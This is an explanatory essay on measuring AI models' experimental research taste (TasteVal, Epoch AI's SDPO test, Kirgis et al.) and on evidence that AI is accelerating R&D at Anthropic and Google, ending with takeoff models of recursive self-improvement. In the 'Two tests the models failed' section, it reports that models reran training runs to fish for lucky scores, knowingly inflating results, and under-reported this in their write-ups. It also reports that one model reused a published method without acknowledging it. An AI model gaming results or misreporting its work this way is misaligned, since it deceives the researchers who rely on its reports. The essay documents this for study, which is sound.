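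## How well do AI models choose experiments?

Faulty code can waste as much of an agent's compute budget as bad ideas can, so tests that give an agent a whole project, as RSIGym does, reveal little about its taste. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure taste separately, and published their results in October 2026. The model being tested acts as the Researcher, which decides which experiments to run and interprets their results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 always acts as the Coder, which writes and runs the code. Because the Coder stays the same, differences between runs should come from the Researcher's judgment.

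### Forty hours on one chip

TasteVal has eight tasks, on topics including choosing training data, training small language models, predicting human preferences and defending models against adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that they cannot leak into the training data of future models, but they published an unused task as an example.

In that example, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection. The score is the model's average error at predicting text, with every language counting equally. The pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and it includes spam, menus and cookie notices. The Researcher might begin with an unfiltered selection that gives every language the same share. To build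 it, the Coder would have to repeat all the Zulu text more than four times. After seeing the error for each language, the Researcher might test whether using less Zulu without repeats works better, or whether removing junk matters more than balancing the languages.

Each Researcher can use one H100 for 40 hours, and the whole attempt can last up to 120 hours. Time the Researcher spends thinking while the chip is idle does not count towards the 40. The Researcher describes each experiment in words, and a monitoring model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another monitor checks that the Coder's reports contain no suggestions or conclusions. The Researcher can see how each solution scores on one set of data, but its final score comes from a second set that it never sees.

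Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours. The experts then directed the same Coder under the same limits as the models, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counts as the expert baseline. A model's result is the average of its six attempts at each task, so a model has to do better than a typical expert in the study to match the baseline. But the best researcher at a frontier lab may still do better than the best of about three people per task.

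### Working out a compute multiplier

On each task, a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's final solution scores 1. Suppose the expert reaches 1 at the end of the 40 hours, and a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The model needed half the compute for the same result, so its compute multiplier on that task is 40/20 = 2.

On another task, the model finishes at 0.6, which the expert reached after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The comparison always uses the final score of whichever run did worse, because both runs reached it. The geometric mean of the two tasks' multipliers is the square root of 2 × 0.25, or 0.71, so the model needs about 1.4 times as much compute as the expert. The ratios of the final scores, 1.5 and 0.6, have a geometric mean of 0.95, so the model's scores are on average only 5% lower than the expert's.

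This method breaks down for models far from the expert's level. For example, once a model passes the expert's final score, its later progress doesn't affect its multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever reference is closest to it in age (OpenAI's GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0) and then convert the result into a multiplier relative to the expert. If a new model needs half as much compute as the best runs of Opus 5.0, and those runs need two thirds as much as the expert, the new model's multiplier is 3. The figures for the newest models are thus indirect, but measuring every model directly against the experts barely changes the trend over time.

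### What TasteVal found

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models. The table lists ten of them, at or near their highest reasoning settings. The last column compares each model's final score with the expert's, regardless of how many of the 40 hours either took to reach it.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
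| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, and scoring everyone on the other seven gives it 2.25. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, which includes pay of $119 an hour.

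Between 2023 and December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in these trends than in any one model's multiplier.

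The final score and the compute multiplier may disagree because scores tend to rise quickly at the start of a run and then level off. Suppose an expert reaches 0.5 after 4 hours and 1 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.5 has a multiplier of 0.1, and one that finishes at 1 has a multiplier of 1, so doubling the final score raises the multiplier tenfold. The table shows a similar pattern. From o1 to GPT-5.2, the final score rose 3.2-fold and the compute multiplier fourfold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose only 1.6-fold, but the compute multiplier rose 8.2-fold. Some of the acceleration since December 2025 may therefore come from models reaching scores where small gains take many more hours, rather than from judgment improving faster.

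The compute saving is real, but a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that results will be 2.3 times better. On this scale, Opus 5.5's final results were only 14% better than the best expert's.

### Good tuning and no inventions

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance between runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, which made it harder to drop a bad idea partway through. The best experts cancelled more than five experiments per attempt, while Fable 5.1 cancelled fewer than one. A model that learned these ordinary good habits might do better without having better ideas.

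Recent models are better at using the whole budget. GPT-5 improved its solution after the first 30 hours in only 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Older models often found one workable solution and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings.

To see how original the solutions were, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe with adjusted settings, "composed" ones combine published components in a new way, "modified" ones change the structure of at least one component, and "invented" ones include at least one component not found in the literature. None of the 540 qualified as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments, including failed and rejected ideas, from the most successful runs.

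Runs with higher compute multipliers contained more composed and modified solutions. Tuned solutions were the majority only in runs with multipliers below 0.5. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one modified solution in 30.

The experts invented nothing either. Of their roughly 25 submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. TasteVal therefore does not show that people are more inventive than models, but the human sample is too small to rule it out. The experts' true rate of invention could still be as high as one in eight. For the models, the same calculation gives a limit of about one in 180, if we treat their submissions as independent.

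### Changing the conditions

Separating the Researcher from the Coder could have held the models back, since the Researcher never sees the code. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 with separate roles, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The single agent cost about half as much and did roughly three times as many training runs, but it scored its work half as often. An adviser that only describes experiments in words may therefore lose little by not working with the code directly.

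More reasoning partly made up for limited experiment compute. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Going from low to maximum effort therefore saved as much experiment compute as a 2.2-fold gain in taste, although the intervals for the three settings overlap. The further gain from forcing the model to think between experiments could be due to chance.

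The models did much worse without a clear measure of success. In frontier research, people usually have to build their own, often imperfect, measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this on four tasks by hiding the scores, the scoring program and the data for checking solutions. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models usually built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

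With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, since the experts could see scores while they worked and might also have done worse without them. Still, a halving would put Opus 5.5 at about 1.1, roughly level with the best expert rather than well ahead.

A Researcher that could predict the result of an experiment would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, along with the preceding experiments and their scores, and asked them to predict each score. They measured the error relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change in score gives an average error of 0.61. No forecaster could get below about 0.21, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results.

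Models have closed about half the gap between those two numbers. Their error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This gradual improvement in foresight probably doesn't explain why the compute multiplier rose sharply in December 2025. Even the best models still have to run most experiments to find out whether they work, much as the sceptics would expect.

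### Two tests the models failed

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could discover a method instead of improving a solution. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 chip-hours, 75 times the budget in TasteVal, to invent a new way of training a language model after pre-training. They had no internet access, and their target was the gain from a method devised by humans and published too recently for either model to know it.

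*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). When a model learns to write code by trial and error, it normally receives a single score for each attempt. But a failed program also produces an error message showing what went wrong. SDPO turns these messages into a much more detailed training signal, without needing a stronger model as a teacher.

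Sol's method achieved at most 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15% of the gain. Sol seems to have arrived at this method by copying ones it had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by luck, and their records show they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up did not mention its own. This differs from TasteVal, where models tended to ignore luck. A human would have to check all such work, which would use up some of the time the AI saves.

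Newer models that had probably seen SDPO during training still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several negative experiments, the mistake Sutskever warned about of dropping a correct idea after a failed test. Fable 5 fell short even with the full text of the original paper. So besides knowing what to try, the models needed the skill to implement it and the judgment to tell a bad idea from a bad test of it.

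In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a still broader test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables has been given. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper, with $3,000 for running the model and extra money for chips. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

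They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors, who found them reasonable.

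The failures came later, when the agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them after weak results. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent gave up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days writing up a negative result. Both finished with more than half of their thinking budget unused.

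AI reviewers told the agents about many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. The agents' uninformative tests and premature verdicts are direct evidence of weak experimental taste.

A second attempt at the data question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in similar ways, except that it used up its thinking budget in just over two days. Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But they released their logs, and the rejected papers fell well short of acceptance.

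### How both pictures can hold

Part of the difference arises because Kirgis and colleagues tested older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.84 and 0.59 on TasteVal, below the best experts. Opus 5.0 and its successors do better. But model age does not explain the whole conflict, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both have TasteVal multipliers above 1.5 and still fell short of SDPO.

The tests also differ in the people they compare models with. A TasteVal expert worked on a problem for a median of 67 hours with one chip. Epoch AI chose a research team's finished method as its target because the method worked. Most researchers trying to beat a strong baseline in 3,000 chip-hours would probably also fail to match that method. The 15% therefore shows how far Sol was from one successful human result, but not how it compares with a typical researcher given the same task.

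In *An apple-picking model of AI R&D*, published by METR, Cunningham and Shetty argue that some optimisations are deeper than others. Their main example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One deep contribution was Muon, an optimiser that people developed through original research in October 2024, which cut the training time by 21%. AI successes are typically shallower. For example, an AI system improved a chip program used by the protein-folding model AlphaFold, beating the best human version by more than 15%. The experts who had set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best humans, "but executed better".

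TasteVal mostly rewards this second skill. A Researcher can do well by finding and combining several published techniques, then adjusting the result against a quick, reliable score. Models have read far more of the literature than any expert, and they can keep checking settings without getting bored. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives similar evidence from a pilot in which people tried to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

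To find something like SDPO or Muon, a researcher has to do more than combine known parts and must keep working on an idea that doesn't work yet, find out why it fails and change the approach. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad at this even when their first ideas were good. A clear score helps with tuning, because each experiment shows which direction is better. It helps less with a new idea that may do worse than the old method until all its parts are right.

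The practical importance of this gap depends on how much frontier progress comes from each kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know, and outsiders cannot check. Lambert describes labs as spending most of their research compute on fairly well understood improvements. If that is accurate, TasteVal is more relevant than it looks. But in a lab, results arrive more slowly than in TasteVal, and improvements have to keep working at a much larger scale. Nobody has measured a model's compute multiplier under those conditions, which forecasts of self-improving AI need.

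### Matching researchers' preferences

Another way to test taste, without the expense of running experiments, is to check whether models agree with experts about which ideas are good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research in *TASTE*. They had Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better than the other.

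Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, barely above chance, and all the other models were within the range that guessing would produce. More thinking helped Fable 5, which agreed 48% of the time at its lowest effort. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to.

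Disagreement among the experts limits how much such a test can show. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. If one proposal in each pair is truly better and experts make independent mistakes, two experts who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53% then means that each expert is right only about 62% of the time, and the 77% agreement on the final pairs means that each is right about 87% of the time. A model could therefore match every label and still be wrong about one pair in eight, and it would share any bias that the experts have in common.

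In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use citations as a sign of which work other scientists valued. They train a model by reinforcement learning to compare two papers and pick the better one, and they apply the same signal to proposing new ideas. Citations are plentiful and reflect the views of far more people than a panel of ten researchers.

Citations also reward fashionable topics, famous authors and useful datasets. More importantly, a finished paper reports its results, whereas a researcher choosing an experiment has to judge the idea before any results exist. The failed ideas that a lab wants to avoid paying for are mostly missing from the literature.

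TasteVal compares judgments with the actual results of experiments, which makes it stronger evidence about experimental taste. This works only because the problem is fixed and a score arrives within hours. No one can quickly score the choice of which problem to work on, so expert opinion and the citation record are still the main evidence about that part of research taste.

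## Has AI already sped up the labs?

The best outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. These details come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a long summary of the assessment.

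If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would now be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. All these figures cover only well-specified tasks with clear answers. Bot Mutiny says METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

### The benchmark behind the estimate

The public part of the case depends on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

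Much of the acceleration can't be seen from outside the labs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and no other change of pace. Newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the same scores, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for that lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's series the better guide. The benchmarks are also close to saturated, so small differences between the newest models are hard to measure.

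A jump of this size has happened before without AI doing the research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which labs train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline period begins at almost the same time, so Anthropic has apparently doubled a pace that was already fast. But the earlier jump shows that one new training method can nearly double the rate on an index like this. The size of the latest jump is therefore weak evidence about its cause, and METR thinks non-AI factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

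Most of the case for crediting AI with speeding up the labs is not public. Anthropic redacted algorithmic progress estimates, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers cannot check this because Anthropic also redacted the analysis. That redaction matters most for judging whether chips or ideas limit progress.

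METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic's estimate of its AI speedup was close to a threshold, and the company worded it differently in public and in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low. The private version also acknowledged that Anthropic might plausibly exceed 2 overall, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk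 Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Training runs and experiments

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth cannot explain a change of pace, so training compute would have had to start growing faster. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, so effective compute grew ninefold. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace requires 81-fold growth a year. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, training compute would have had to grow 27-fold a year instead of threefold. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in pre-training and reinforcement learning, where such a change would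 be hard to miss.

If final runs take only a tenth of R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, a lab can double its experiments while its main runs stay on trend. Karthik Tadepalli bases his objection to the 80% figure on this possibility and on his point that a lab with faster researchers will buy them more compute.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by K and the lab multiplies its R&D compute by K, progress also rises by a factor of K, with labour accounting for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

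Tadepalli acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that a lab can keep adding chips at the same cost. The lab has to buy extra chips or divert them from training runs and paying customers, and both options get more expensive as it takes more. If costs rise steeply, the lab adds fewer chips and AI deserves more of the credit. By his calculation, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of another chip rises about 2.5-fold each time the lab doubles its R&D compute.

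By outside estimates, Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. But Tadepalli's argument depends on experiment compute having grown faster than it used to, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety research before METR had reached any conclusion. That check might not have settled this anyway, because both kinds of research involve experiments.

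METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. Anthropic had more reason to buy the extra chips because AI made its researchers faster, so it is fair to credit AI with the whole effect. But in a lab that could not get more chips, the same AI would have produced only part of that effect. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. That might mean researchers can do well with few chips, or only that Anthropic can afford many more, and these explanations imply very different values of σ.

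### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to calculate how much faster researchers must be working to double the pace of a whole lab. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates algorithms from training compute. In the invented example, effective compute now has to grow 81-fold a year while training compute still triples, so better algorithms must supply a factor of 27 instead of 3. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress is three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two thirds of the old progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates of the acceleration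 and of AI's share are uncertain.

Next she separates labour from experiment compute. She assumes a Cobb-Douglas function that weights the two equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour when compute stays on trend. To make algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast, AI must then make labour 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²).

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about the old rate. The speed-up from AI therefore has to keep rising to hold the new pace. She puts it at about 10 today, though she calls this very uncertain. As an illustration, if a lab used to need twice as much research input (labour and compute combined) each year to keep algorithmic progress steady, then at 2.5 times the pace it needs 2^2.5, or 5.7, times as much. Hiring and chip purchases on the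 old trend supply a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of 2.8 for AI. Because AI acts only on labour, which has half the weight in research input, the labour speed-up must grow by 2.8², or eightfold, every year.

A lab that started at a labour speed-up of 6.25 would need a speed-up of about 10 after three months and 50 after a year. On these numbers, Cotra's figure is plausible if AI has been the main cause of the acceleration for a few months, but far too low if AI has driven all of it since October 2025.

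The assumption of equal weights matters even more. The table shows the labour speed-up needed at the start, before ideas get harder to find, for three rates of algorithmic progress. In every row except the last, experiment compute stays on its old trend.

| Assumption about labour and compute | 2× progress | 2.5× progress | 3× progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labour's weight 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
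| Cobb-Douglas, labour's weight 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour's weight 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour's weight 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.83 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.71 | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |
| Equal weights, experiment compute grows as fast as labour | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

If compute is the scarcer input, as sceptics believe, researchers must have become many times faster to produce what METR measured. If a speed-up of 20 or 40 times is unbelievable, then labour matters more than sceptics think, Anthropic also ran many more experiments, or its progress did not really double. The bottom row shows Tadepalli's case, in which researchers need to be only two to three times as fast.

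The required labour speed-up depends as much on METR's starting figure as on the weights. With Cotra's method and equal weights, the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found across all developers requires a labour speed-up of only about 2.6 to 3.2 times. An overall acceleration of 3 times, the top of METR's plausible range, would require a labour speed-up of 16 to 25 times.

Cotra cites as support informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their gain from internal models at about 12 times. These reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

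Estimates from earlier in the year were much lower. Anthropic had suggested that AI made its staff about four times as productive. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, read this straightforwardly as meaning that the company would be equally happy without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. He doubted that the gain was so large, and guessed about 1.55 times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By Cotra's method, that would speed up overall progress by about 12 to 16%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

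Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if each line were as useful as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's total output under every standard model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

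### Google's two accounts

By contrast, Google's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, though some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. According to a Decrypt article from October, AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

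Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement. He described it as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster launches in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, and he did not claim that the process runs on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

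The two statements can both be true. As Amdahl's law implies, AI could help a great deal with several stages of the work without making the whole process much faster. The four models released in five weeks also offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they don't necessarily reflect four improvements in the underlying methods. In July, METR (2026) called capability scores a lagging measure, because a gain from better research appears only once a lab has built a model using that research. Google's October report may therefore have missed a speed-up that Kavukcuoglu could see in his teams' daily work by late November.

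Each company also had reasons to describe its progress as it did. A safety report that found a large acceleration would raise questions about whether Google should keep building so fast. An executive describing successful launches has reason to praise the technology behind them. The October report is better evidence because it is based on a measurement, though Google designed the index and judged the result itself.

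Anthropic's pace could have doubled while Google's barely changed if Anthropic's researchers hand more of their work to agents than Google's do. This difference would also fit METR's lower estimate for all developers together, but METR's other explanations fit it too.

### Advice and agents

An advisory model would do only part of what AI now does at these companies. Anthropic reports that code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for engineers to copy and paste. Output climbed more steeply in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. This pattern is only weak evidence that advice alone does little, because the models of 2024 were poor advisers and lines of code are the measure that good advice would change least. An adviser who talks a researcher out of a pointless experiment,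 for example, reduces the amount of code.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents at Google already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models. The tasks described in reports of the Kavukcuoglu interview include designing a new architecture, which takes judgment, and debugging and generating training data, which are mostly implementation.

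Comments by Anthropic staff, quoted by Tadepalli, suggest that more of the gain came from trying more ideas than from choosing better ones. One said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said the company was no longer limited by code, only by ideas and compute. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". If these accounts are right, AI has mostly removed the limit on how fast researchers can implement ideas, and the speed-up could slow unless models become better at choosing experiments or the lab keeps adding chips.

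Controlled experiments have not isolated the effect of AI advice either. The METR pilot with the training program randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, so its result is better evidence of cause than a company's record over time. But people and AI worked on the program together, so the pilot can't separate the effect of better suggestions from that of better coding.

A benchmark index cannot show whether a lab sped up by running more experiments or by choosing better ones. The imaginary lab that finds 20 improvements a month from 400 tests could double its progress by running 800 tests of the same quality, which would take more chips and agents to write the code. A good adviser could instead help it raise its success rate from one in twenty to one in ten with the same 400 tests. The lab's models would improve equally fast either way. Anthropic could tell which happened by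 comparing the number of experiments and chip-hours it used per adopted improvement before and after October 2025.

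## Can better taste feed on itself without more compute?

A better adviser can raise a lab's success rate, and a higher success rate can help the lab build a better adviser sooner. Each round of improvement could then arrive faster than the last, even without more chips. But ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, which slows each round. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect that if software progress ever keeps accelerating on fixed hardware, better research taste will be the main cause.

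### The condition for acceleration

The group's AI Futures Model has two central equations:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

S is algorithmic efficiency, which starts at 1, and dS/dt is the rate at which it rises. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, combined in a formula like Davidson's with ρ at about −0.16. Taste is how much the lab learns from each experiment. Because taste multiplies throughput, improving it can speed up progress beyond the limit that extra labour reaches when chips are scarce.

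The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the second equation by S gives the growth rate of S, which is research effort divided by S^β. At β = 0.4, each time efficiency doubles, the lab needs about 1.32 (2^0.4) times as much research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

If chips and coding labour are fixed, throughput stays the same and only taste can raise research effort. In the model, an AI's taste grows as a power of effective compute, which now rises only with efficiency, S. Taste is therefore S^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles when efficiency doubles once. The growth rate is proportional to S^(m−β), so growth accelerates only if m exceeds β. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity.

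With m = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a doubling of efficiency improves taste by 52%. The lab needs 32% more effort to keep growing at the same rate, so the growth rate rises by 15% (2^0.2 = 1.15). With m = 0.3, taste improves by 23% and the growth rate falls by 7% (2^−0.1 = 0.93). The table shows a lab whose first doubling takes six months, with β = 0.4 throughout.

| m | Change in growth per doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
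|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +15% | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.4 | none | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.3 | −7% | 11 months | 84 months |

In the first row, doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 months. Something would have to stop the process before then, and the full model puts an upper limit on taste. In the last row, progress slows, but the lab still becomes a thousand times more efficient in seven years.

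### How fast taste improves

Nobody had measured m, so *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) estimates it from the gap between median and top researchers and the speed at which AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. In its median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. At these values, taste doubles once for about every four doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the one before.

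In 38% of Eli Lifland's simulations, however, the doublings got faster. In 17%, each took at most 70% as long as the last, the rate behind the *AI 2027* forecast. The outcome is uncertain because the median case is close to the threshold. Under the model's assumption that the best researchers have 3.7 times the taste of the median one, an m of 0.248 means AI taste rises about 0.4 standard deviations on the human scale each time efficiency doubles. Growth would hold steady at 0.5 standard deviations.

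The idea goes back to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online comment whose author guessed that the very best researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile. The two groups have almost the same brains, genes and experience. The author reasoned that if such small differences matter so much, human taste is probably nowhere near its limit. This is a good reason to expect room above the human level, but it is weak evidence of how quickly an AI would improve beyond that level, which is what m measures. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates the human pattern a long way. One reader worked out that it implies someone nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times better, but had no idea whether that was true.

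### How fast ideas get harder to find

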